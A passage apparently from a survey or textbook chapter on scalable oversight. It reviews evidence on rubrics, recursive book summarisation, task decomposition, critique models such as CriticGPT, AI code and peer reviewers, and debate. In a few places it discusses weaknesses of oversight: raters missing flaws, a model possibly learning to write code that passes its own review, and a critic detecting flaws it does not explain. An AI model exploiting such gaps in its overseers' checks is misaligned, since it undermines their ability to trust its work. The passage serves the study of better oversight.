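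The two raters used both sets of criteria but never rated without any, so we can't tell from the 92% how much the good criteria helped. Tests of models do include a condition without criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of model raters, from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that adding brief examples to a criterion improved agreement between people and model raters, while letting a model expand the criteria at length cut it by 15 to 20%.

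Even good criteria can produce bad verdicts if an output has to pass every one of them. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) measured this with a model as rater, on answers that were either faithful to their source or contained hallucinations, meaning claims the source does not support:

| How the model judged | Faithful answers passed | Hallucinated answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% |
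| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

False alarms explain the middle column. If each check wrongly fails a faithful answer with probability f, and the checks err independently, a faithful answer passes all n checks with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 8.5%, the formula gives pass rates of 77%, 59% and 41% for three, six and ten checks, close to the measured rates. So even a check that is right about faithful answers more than nine times out of ten is too unreliable to use in a list of ten. When the model read the same ten checks as a single paragraph, it passed 75.0% of the faithful answers, so the way the checks were combined caused more of the wrong rejections than their content did.

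A single accuracy figure can hide how many good outputs a list of checks rejects. On a test set in which nine out of ten answers contain hallucinations, the ten checks would be right 90% of the time and the overall verdict 87%. On a set in which nine out of ten answers are faithful, the checks would be right 47% of the time and the overall verdict 81%. Anyone who introduces a rubric should therefore measure how many good outputs it rejects separately from how many bad ones it catches. People may apply a list less literally than a model does, but the same arithmetic applies to them if failing one criterion is enough to reject an output.

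### Building an output from checked pieces

Criteria are no use to a rater who has no time to read the material. Raters at OpenAI needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, which ruled out collecting thousands of judgements of whole-book summaries. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, replaced the large task with a tree of small ones:

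1. A fixed program cuts the book into pieces of around 600 tokens, at chapter or paragraph breaks where it can.
2. The model summarises each piece in at most 128 tokens. It also sees its summaries of the preceding pieces, so that it has some idea of the story so far.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
4. The program and the model repeat this with the new summaries until a single one covers the book.

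The books averaged over 100,000 words. A typical one produced about 200 pieces and 20 second-level summaries, with two more levels above them.

At every level, raters saw the same text that the model was given. For the lowest-level summaries, this was a passage of the book. At higher levels, it was a series of model-written summaries, and raters judged the new summary against those rather than the book. They looked for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and at higher levels also for a sense of the larger story. They judged each summary relative to its length, so that a long one could not be rated higher just for including more.

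The researchers trained GPT-3 models with 6 and 175 billion parameters using the usual stages of RLHF. Raters wrote the example summaries and made the comparisons. Training began with the opening pieces of each book, then added the first summary at the second level, and later covered the whole tree, because raters can do little with a high-level task when the summaries below it are poor. Wu and colleagues describe the approach as a form of iterated amplification, in which people use a model's help with subtasks to provide the training signal for a better model.

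A single small task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book. At the lowest level, writing a summary took about 6.5 minutes, including reading, and each comparison took 1.8 minutes when the rater made three from the same passage.

The researchers tested the models on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which the models had not seen in training. Two people read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model, just over 5% received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but the model's average was still well below the human average. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events.

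Whole-book summaries scored clearly lower than the summaries at any single step. This is the more important finding for oversight, because raters could be satisfied with every step and still end up with a poor result. One reason is that a high-level rater assumes the lower-level summaries are correct. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the wider chapter shows that he is asking for a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he wanted her hand in marriage. A rater one level up cannot know this is wrong, and would mark down a summary that left out the supposed proposal.

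A simplified example shows how quickly small error rates build up. Suppose a program cuts a 100,000-word book into 1,000-word pieces, and each summary is a tenth as long as its input. The 100 pieces give 100 summaries of 100 words. Joined together, these make 10,000 words, or ten new pieces, which give ten summaries, and those ten give one. The book has needed 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 summaries. If each is sound with probability 0.99, independently of the others, then

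P(all 111 are sound) = 0.99¹¹¹ ≈ 0.33

so about one book in three comes through without an unsound summary anywhere. With the roughly 220 summaries of a real tree, the figure is 11%. For nine books in ten to come through clean, the error rate in the 111-summary example would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand.

This calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because any particular event passes through only three summaries on its way to the top, and all three are sound 97% of the time. Many mistakes also concern details that the next summary drops anyway. But assuming independence is optimistic, since the model reads its earlier summaries as context and can carry a misunderstanding forward. Summaries can also lose something important without making an error. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds through details too small for any chapter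 summary to mention. Each summary may be right to leave them out, but the final summary then misses a main theme of the book.

Training on the upper levels did not solve the problem. Models trained on whole trees did about as well as models trained only on the first part of each tree, and the last large model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers could not fully explain this, but they found that raters agreed less with each other when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so errors at the lower levels also made ratings at the upper levels less reliable.

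As a remedy, they suggest that raters judge the summary against the book itself, using the lower summaries as a guide and opening the original text wherever something looks doubtful. A person can already trace an isolated fact down the tree to its source. The team did not try this approach, partly because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can take in a whole novel, so they need the tree much less, but a rater still needs a day and a half of work to read the novel.

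### Rewriting a finished solution in parts

A program is easier to split well than a novel, because a function can have a clear job and a test can show whether the parts still work together. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote a program for a contest problem, and a model then reorganised it into functions with a description of what each was for. To preserve the program's behaviour, an automatic check rejected any reorganised version whose output on the test cases differed from the original's.

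The researchers scored a split by how much it helped someone repair the program. If s(t) is the share of tests the program passes after t minutes of repair work, the split's assistive value over a session of T minutes is

η = ∫₀ᵀ s(t) dt

which is the area under the curve of program quality over time. Say a program starts out passing 20% of its tests, and the session lasts 60 minutes. If a programmer fixes it completely at minute 20, with no partial progress before that, the score is 0.2 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 44. If the fix comes at minute 40, the score is 28. The measure therefore rewards both getting the program right and getting it right quickly.

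To learn which splits score well, the researchers had people repair differently divided versions of the same programs and explain what had helped or hindered them. They picked five pairs, each with a better and a worse split and a comment on the difference, and put them in the prompts for three steps:

1. A model critiques an ordinary split, predicting what a programmer would complain about.
2. A model refines the split in line with the critique, producing several candidates.
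3. A model ranks the candidates by how much it expects them to help, and the winner goes to the programmer.

Thirty programmers took part, including 11 experts, some of them olympiad medallists. The trial used 30 problems on which GPT-4's program failed at least one test, and the human study took 177 hours in total.

| | Unaided | With the learned split |
|---|---|---|
| Programs fully repaired by non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
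| Programs fully repaired by experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Time for non-experts to reach 68% of tests passed | 40 minutes | 12 minutes |

With help, non-experts matched unaided experts. Almost all the benefit came on hard problems, those that took non-experts more than 40 minutes. The learned splits also did better than a mechanical rule that turned every loop and branch into its own function. Useful splits tended to separate special cases from the main logic or make the overall plan visible. In one program about opening and closing doors, the new layout showed that the code treated each door separately, although the problem linked them.

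People were poor at predicting which splits would help. When they compared two versions without repairing either, their preference matched the measured value 49.5% of the time. GPT-4's preference, when it was given examples of past repairs, matched 78.1% of the time. A team that picks a version by asking raters which they like is therefore choosing more or less at random, and should instead measure how well raters do with each.

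The trial measured how well people repaired programs, not how well they judged them. Every program was faulty, so the trial could not test whether a neat layout leads people to accept bad code or reject good code. Wen and colleagues also say they did not test programs with mostly subtle errors that people overlook. They did test judgement with GPT-4 as the rater. Its accuracy at telling whether its own programs were correct rose from 10.2% to 42.9% on one set of problems, still below the 50% expected from random guessing, and from 26.7% to 62.5% on another.

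Two experiments in mathematics come closer to judging. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, randomly assigned 125 people to one of four layouts of the same worked solutions to grade-school problems. Each person checked ten solutions and, if one was wrong, had to name the faulty step. People given ordinary text detected 73.5% of errors. The other layouts added a summary of the given numbers and coloured the variables, and most showed one step at a time. People using these detected between 80.6% and 85.6% of errors and worked slightly faster. The best layout was a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the ones calculated from it. However, 450 of the 500 solutions contained a planted error in a known step. The study therefore tests finding errors much more than recognising sound solutions, and real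 raters do not usually expect 90% of answers to be wrong.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had 19 students judge answers to harder, competition-level problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. The difference could easily be chance, with about 150 judgements in each condition, but there is no sign that the explanation helped. In larger tests with models as raters, rewriting explanations in a clearer style did not help the raters catch errors either. The raters did better when the rewritten explanation added new information, such as a disagreement with the model's other attempts at the problem or the result of an outside fact check.

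These findings are compatible. A better layout helps readers find a flaw that is visible in the solution but hard to spot, such as a bug or an arithmetic slip, though it can't supply a fact the solution leaves out.

### Which tasks resist splitting?

The research organisation Ought spent several years on this question under the name factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate parts of it to up to 100 fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes. Every copy then gets 100 assistants of its own. The question is which problems such a hierarchy could solve when nobody in it sees the whole problem.

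Ought (2020) tested judgement under these conditions with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims, each with supporting quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to rebut it. Raters who had not read the review each saw a single step. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

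| What raters saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step each | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The method caught nearly all the false claims but also rejected more than half of the true ones, much like the ten-item checklist. These figures make the method look better than it was, because Ought chose the threshold for passing a step after seeing the results, to keep wrong acceptances rare. Other reasonable settings for the full trees gave accuracies of 55 to 67%. Raters often disagreed widely about the same step. With about 50 claims, the difference between the last two rows is negligible, so the experiment does not show that splitting an argument further improved the judgement.

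Ought examined nine false claims that got through under a more ordinary setting. In eight, raters had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that he was glad because of its politics. He was in fact pleased by its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and a quotation cannot show that evidence is missing.

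Other claims depended on context scattered through the text. A review called some activists "kids" and "brats", which made it sound as if they were in high school. Remarks elsewhere, such as a mention that one had graduated from college, showed that they were childish adults, but no short quotation could correct the impression. True claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may convey over two paragraphs that a film is good without stating it in any one sentence.

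Work splits well when someone can specify each part without explaining the whole. In Ought's relay programming experiment, each person spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem and then passed the code to someone who had not seen it before. The relays solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. A participant quoted in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* recalls that a problem about primes needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. A novel or a film review has no part that can be separated like this, because the meaning of a passage may depend on any other passage.

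Defenders of decomposition reply that the experiments used poor procedures, which could be improved. Ought proposed letting experts rebut an argument in their own words, simplifying the steps, training raters and having several people check each claim before it is used, but had not tried these changes. Defenders also argue that people should not have to design the splits. The programming study supports this, since a model learned to divide programs in helpful ways that people could not identify in advance. But each programmer in that study could see the whole program, so it offers no evidence about raters who see only fragments.

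The most ambitious reply is that the trees were too small. A few people with ten minutes each were unlikely to match an expert, and the theory is about hierarchies of thousands of steps, most of them automated. Ought expected deeper trees to capture nuances that a few quotations miss, and hoped that a tree five levels deep would settle a wider range of claims than a tree two levels deep.

The rule for combining verdicts becomes much more demanding as arguments get deeper. If each claim rests on three others, raters must judge 1 + 3 = 4 steps in a two-level argument, about the average in the experiment, and 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps in a five-level one. If every step must pass and errors are independent, raters have to pass valid steps 99.4% of the time to accept even half of the true claims at that depth. Looser rules, such as accepting a claim when most of its support holds up, would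 tolerate more rater mistakes, but they would also let through an argument with one fatal gap, the kind of flaw Ought's raters most often missed.

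## Giving raters written critiques

Ought's raters most often went wrong by failing to notice that evidence was missing. A comment pointing out the gap might have corrected them. Critiques are useful because confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it. The model that writes the critiques doesn't always have to be right, because raters can discard bad comments. The method fails if the model overlooks the same flaws as the raters, or if raters can't tell its real findings from invented ones.

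### A critic for summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested the idea at OpenAI. Their model summarised one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. People wrote examples of several linked tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned a single model on all of them:

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | A question about a passage | A summary |
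| Detecting flaws | The question and a summary | Yes or no: does the summary have a flaw? |
| Critiquing | The question and a summary | A description of a flaw |
| Judging critiques | The question, a summary and a critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? |
| Refining | The question and a summary, with or without a critique | A better summary |

In one example, the passage describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and its last words identify him as Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention the video game, and the refined version did.

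The same model did every task, so the critiques drew on the same knowledge as the summaries. It was trained only to imitate people's examples, so its critiques could at best make raters more thorough and were unlikely to raise a point that no rater would have thought of.

In the trial, raters wrote as many different critiques of a summary as they could. When they had help, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, ordered by its estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt any of them with a click. Some summaries came from the model, some from people, and some from people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect.

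Raters who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than unaided raters in roughly the same time. They adopted about as many of the model's critiques as unaided raters wrote in total, edited only 15.3% of those, and wrote about half as many of their own as unaided raters did. The largest gains were in minor flaws and omissions from the summaries, though raters also found more serious errors. The help also raised the share of the model's summaries in which raters found a flaw from 54% to 78%, and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

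These figures alone don't show that the raters became more accurate, because they might have been accepting bad critiques. The misleading summaries provide a better test, because their writers had recorded the intended flaw and later judged which of the raters' critiques were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Unaided | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
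| Critiques that the summary's writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The 18-point gain in the first row is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. But the raters still missed the intended flaw more than half the time, on texts that took them at most about ten minutes to judge. Every misleading summary was designed to have a flaw, so this part of the trial can't show how often critiques turn people against a sound summary. Saunders and colleagues had first tried helping raters compare answers, the judgement RLHF normally uses, but found that task harder to work with.

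### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

A critic can help only with the flaws it describes. To see how much it leaves out, Saunders and colleagues had the model write two answers to a question and then chose between them in two ways. The first method kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. The second had the model critique both answers and a person rate how serious each valid criticism was, then kept the answer with the less serious criticism. If the first method chooses better, the model has information about the answers' quality that its critiques do not convey.

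For summaries, the first method picked better answers, and its advantage stayed about the same in larger models. It also worked better on a type of logic puzzle. Choosing by critique worked better on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions, so the gap depends on the task.

The gap in summaries may have an innocent explanation. The model could have learned that a writer with a recognisable style makes more mistakes, and scored the summary on that basis without identifying what was wrong with it. More worryingly, a model might detect that an answer has an important flaw but give the rater nothing to check. A simple precaution is to send answers to a second rater when the model scores them as flawed but its critique identifies no serious problem.

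### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

Training a better critic requires people to judge critiques, which is difficult when nobody knows what is wrong with the output. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, got round this by having people put the flaws in themselves. Their critic for computer code, CriticGPT, belongs to the GPT-4 family. The contractors who trained it came from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT. The procedure has four steps:

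1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote and describes it as if they had caught it in review. They check that the current critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on their own description. They score each from 1 to 7 on whether it mentions the inserted bug, whether it misses anything severe, whether it contains nitpicks or invented problems, how concise it is and how good it is overall.
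3. The researchers train a reward model on the overall rankings and then train the critic against it, as in ordinary RLHF.
4. When the critic is in use, a search produces 28 candidate critiques for each answer and picks one.

In one case, a user had asked for a Python function that makes a list of n empty lists. ChatGPT's version was correct:

`return [[] for _ in range(n)]`

The contractor changed it to:

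`return [[]] * n`

Both versions print the same result, so a rater who runs the function once will see nothing wrong. But the second version repeats a single list n times, so an item added to one of the lists appears in all of them.

The search in step 4 controls how much the critic reports. It makes the critic quote a passage of code, generates four possible comments on it, keeps the two best critiques so far, and extends each with further comments over three more rounds. It then picks the candidate with the highest value of

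reward-model score + bonus × number of passages flagged

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and invented problems. The bonus can be changed without retraining the critic. In most of the experiments, the chosen critique flagged four passages on average.

Inserted bugs are imperfect training data because they differ from the mistakes that models make on their own. Before the search was added, the trained critic had learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. But critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to. Anyone who trains a critic on inserted bugs should therefore test it separately on natural errors.

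### What CriticGPT did for raters

For comparison, McAleese and colleagues had contractors write critiques of the same code. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. They still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. On natural errors, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 62.8% of the time, without knowing which was which. Earlier raters had already caught all of these natural errors, so they were easier to spot than the errors raters most need help with.

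The critic also found problems in answers that had passed review. The researchers ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the person found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers by a similar amount.

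The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, for example, reviewing those would find problems in 6% of the whole set. That is no more than a second rating of every answer would find, but it would take a quarter of the work. There were also no reference answers, so some reviewers may have accepted wrong criticisms.

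In another experiment, contractors started from a review containing CriticGPT's comments. They mostly kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. The resulting reviews were more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained more invented problems than the reviews of unaided contractors but fewer than CriticGPT's, mainly because contractors filtered its comments.

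None of these measurements shows whether raters reached the right verdict. McAleese and colleagues tested this directly with pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems. In each pair, one solution passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy.

The critic in this test was an early version without the search, and contractors saw only one critique of each solution. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because it had a single attempt at each solution, while they had sampled a very large number of solutions to find problems on which people struggled to tell right from wrong. Training also involves many attempts, so the compute given to a critic may need to grow with the compute used to produce the answers.

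### Balancing missed flaws against false alarms

One of CriticGPT's reviews shows why more comments are not always better. A user had asked for a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", and CriticGPT correctly noted that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass this check. But it also warned that opening files in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities, which is a poor reason to mark code down. A rater has to spend time on both comments and may believe both.

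Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for deciding which comments are worth making. They wrote it for the code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max models. The expected value of a comment is

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

where p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the cost it saves if it is, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the damage done by a false alarm. The value is positive when

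p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm does ten minutes' worth of further damage. The comment is then worth making in these cases:

| Flaw | Time saved if the comment is correct | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Security hole | 40 hours | Above 0.6% |
| Ordinary bug | 1 hour | Above 21% |
| Confusing variable name | 8 minutes | Above 83% |
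| Typo in a private notebook | 3 minutes | Never worth it |

The critic should therefore need less confidence to report a serious problem than a minor one. It should report a possible disaster even on slight evidence, but comment on style only if it is nearly certain.

Checking can take much longer than five minutes. In a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz (2025) said that the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to assess review comments found it very hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code was not their own. She had several times dismissed comments on her own code, then discovered after an hour's work that they were right. If checking takes an hour, a comment about the ordinary bug in the table breaks even only if it is certain to be correct. Critiques that come with evidence, such as an input that makes the program fail, are valuable because they take less time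 to check.

For someone collecting ratings, S is mainly the harm of rewarding a flawed output, and F includes the harm of penalising a sound one. Both are hard to express in minutes. McAleese and colleagues point out that the ideal approach would be to train a separate model on the feedback collected at each setting and see which is best, but that is too expensive. A practical substitute is to try a few settings on items with reference answers and compare how many flawed and how many sound outputs raters reject.

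The value of p also depends on how common flaws are. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had the model GPT-5.6 Terra read short programs by Claude Haiku 4.5, all of which had passed the tests that both models could see. After eight readings, it had raised a serious objection to 30.0% of the programs that failed hidden tests and 16.0% of those that passed. If half the programs under review are faulty, 65% of the programs it flags will be faulty ones. If one in ten is faulty, the figure is only 17%:

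(0.1 × 0.30) / (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.16) ≈ 0.17

A critic that looks reliable on a test set full of planted errors may mostly raise false alarms in real use, where errors are rarer. This is another reason to test with the real error rate.

The balance between missed problems and false alarms can change without retraining. Users can instruct OpenAI's reviewer to report anything from only the most critical issues to as many findings as possible, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Trębacz and colleagues reduced both by letting the reviewer see the whole codebase and run code. Earlier systems had usually seen only the changed lines.

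They also advise against using the same reviewer to score a model's code during training and to advise people. In training, they accept more false alarms to catch more errors, and automatic checks can use extra information about the task. Developers stop using a noisy reviewer, so the deployed version makes fewer comments and misses somewhat more errors. Raters need a reviewer somewhere between the two. Like developers, they have limited patience for bad comments, but their judgements are used in training, so the model can be rewarded for flaws they miss.

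### OpenAI's code reviewer in daily use

OpenAI has the reviewer check every pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) in its internal repositories. By October 2025, it was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Trębacz and colleagues report these figures:

- The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
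- Authors changed the code after 46% of its comments on those pull requests, against 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people.
- Within OpenAI, authors responded to 52.7% of comments with a code change, often using Codex to make it.
- More than 80% of the reactions that people left on comments were positive.

These figures suggest that people find the reviewer useful, but they don't measure how accurately anyone judges code. A developer may ignore a correct comment, or change code because of a mistaken one, particularly when an agent can make the change in seconds. The figures also leave out flaws that the reviewer misses. Reactions are optional, and people who leave them may differ from those who don't. No comparison group of developers worked without the reviewer, so we can't tell from the figures how many of the same problems people would have found themselves.

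Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, which is the most relevant evidence in the post, but they give no figure. They also warn that teams may over-rely on the reviews by treating a clean one as a guarantee. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) recommends the tool as an additional reviewer, not as a replacement for human review.

As with the critic for summaries, the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it, so it may have the same blind spots in both roles or learn to write code that passes its own review. OpenAI monitors this by comparing how often the reviewer finds actionable problems in code written by Codex and in code written by people. The rates have stayed similar so far, but this is weak reassurance because nobody knows how many problems each kind of code contains.

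Acceptance rates also vary widely between settings. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions made by people. The AI suggestions they adopted also increased the size and complexity of the code more than the human ones did. These results are compatible with OpenAI's figure because the study covers many agents and counts suggested edits, while OpenAI counts any code change after a comment.

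### Trials on longer code

The most informative trial with people on longer programs is still *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers planted 48 problems in twelve programs of 75 to 528 lines, and 29 experienced developers carried out 72 reviews. The developers worked alone in a third of the reviews, started from a GPT-4 review in another third, and started from a review that pointed out every planted problem in the rest. The researchers wrote these complete reviews themselves but presented them as automatically generated.

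Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems both with and without GPT-4's help. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the problems on average. If developers had kept those and found half of the rest themselves, they would have reached about 71%. That estimate is high because people and models tend to find the same easy problems, but the developers fell far short of it. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and mostly looked at the lines it had commented on. The reviews that started from GPT-4's comments covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the reviews people wrote alone.

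The extra issues in the assisted reviews were mostly minor. One issue that GPT-4 missed was a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. Assistance did not save developers time or make them more confident, even when they started from a complete review, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

Raters of summaries also wrote fewer critiques of their own when they had help, but the critic added more than the raters stopped finding. For the developers, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the person has submitted their own comments, but they did not test this.

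GPT-4 is far weaker than the AI reviewers of late 2026, and a critic that finds 90% of problems would raise the total number found even if people stopped looking for themselves. But newer models still narrow people's attention, and there is little new evidence about this effect. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), an October benchmark of code-review agents, still cites this trial as its reason for being cautious about trusting model-written reviews.

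### Scientific work

Scientific papers are a harder test, because finding a flaw may require knowledge of a small field and a search through data and supplementary files. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and others from AI agents that could also read the papers' code and data. A criticism counted as fully useful if it was correct, highly significant and well supported.

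| Reviewer | Criticisms correct | Criticisms fully useful |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but more often raised something important. Kim and colleagues limited them to five points per paper and consider this a handicap, though it may also have helped by making them leave out their weakest points. About a quarter of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review, and 82% of those were correct. The AI reviewers most often made mistakes because they did not know a subfield's methods, lost track of material across long documents, or treated minor issues as serious.

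Several critics together find more errors than one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Ought's raters were also weak at spotting omissions, so critics may help least with the errors people most need help finding.

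Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also increase when critics work together. When Dong pooled twenty readings from three groups of models, the share of faulty programs flagged rose to 48.2%, but the share of correct programs flagged also rose, to 36.0%. AI critics also tend to repeat each other. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, 21% of pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A second AI critic therefore usually adds less than a second person of similar quality would.

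The wording of the request can matter as much as the number of critics. Dong also had GPT-5.6 Terra check individual steps of scientific programs. When the instructions opened with the whole research problem, it flagged 87.7% of the faulty steps and 68.7% of the correct ones, partly because it flagged single steps for not solving the whole problem. When the instructions specified the step as what to judge, it flagged 72.8% of the faulty steps and 36.0% of the correct ones.

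Ordinary software can do some of the checking. In Dong's experiments, a program that traced each reported number to its source caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their own data, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared throughout. The model flagged 23 of those 25. It makes sense to run such programs first and save the critic and the rater's attention for what the programs cannot check.

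Opinions of AI reviews are increasingly favourable. The AAAI conference added an AI review to each of 22,977 submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred these reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but complained about their length and about misread equations and tables. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they tried, though they also cite two earlier comparisons with conflicting results. These findings concern the quality of the critiques, and a reader with an excellent critique may still reach the wrong verdict, as the contest-programming test showed.

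*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a trial at the machine-learning conference ICML that randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited help. Which policy reviewers were assigned had almost no effect on their scores, their confidence or the decisions on papers, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model anyway, which would have hidden part of any effect. The trial also had no reference answer for whether a paper deserved its score, so even a large effect would not have shown whether help made reviewers more accurate.

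NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, designed a 2026 trial that controls the help more closely. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that the trial randomly assigns reviewers to work without a model, with open-ended help or with structured help. Senior reviewers then assess the reviews without knowing what help each reviewer had. The trial should show whether help produces better reviews, but again not whether the verdicts are right.

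*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a smaller trial in which fifty students will each write a review and lock it before seeing any feedback. The trial then compares AI feedback with the same amount of extra time without it. To measure what the other trials leave out, the researchers will count how many major problems the students find, how many of their major concerns are mistaken, and how often they change a sound judgement for the worse. Locking the reviews first also tests the remedy that Tufano and colleagues proposed for reviewers who look only at what the critic has flagged.

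## Showing raters arguments for both sides

A critique can be wrong, and a rater who could not find a flaw alone may be unable to tell whether the critic has found a real one. Debate adds a second model to answer the critic. The two models argue for opposing answers to a question and attack each other's case, and the rater, usually called the judge in these experiments, decides which answer is right.

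### The procedure

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way of training models. Their version works like this:

1. Both models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

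The models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a claim it would label false. After training, the developer can use a model's opening answer and skip the debate.

Most experiments with people test debate only as an aid to judging. The researchers choose questions with a known right answer and a tempting wrong one, and assign each debater one of the answers. This guarantees a disagreement, but it forces one debater to always argue for something false. They must also decide how many turns each debater gets and whether the judge may ask questions. If only the debaters have read the source material, the judge needs a way to check their quotations. Software usually does this by comparing each quotation with the source and marking exact matches.

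### Why a lie should be hard to defend

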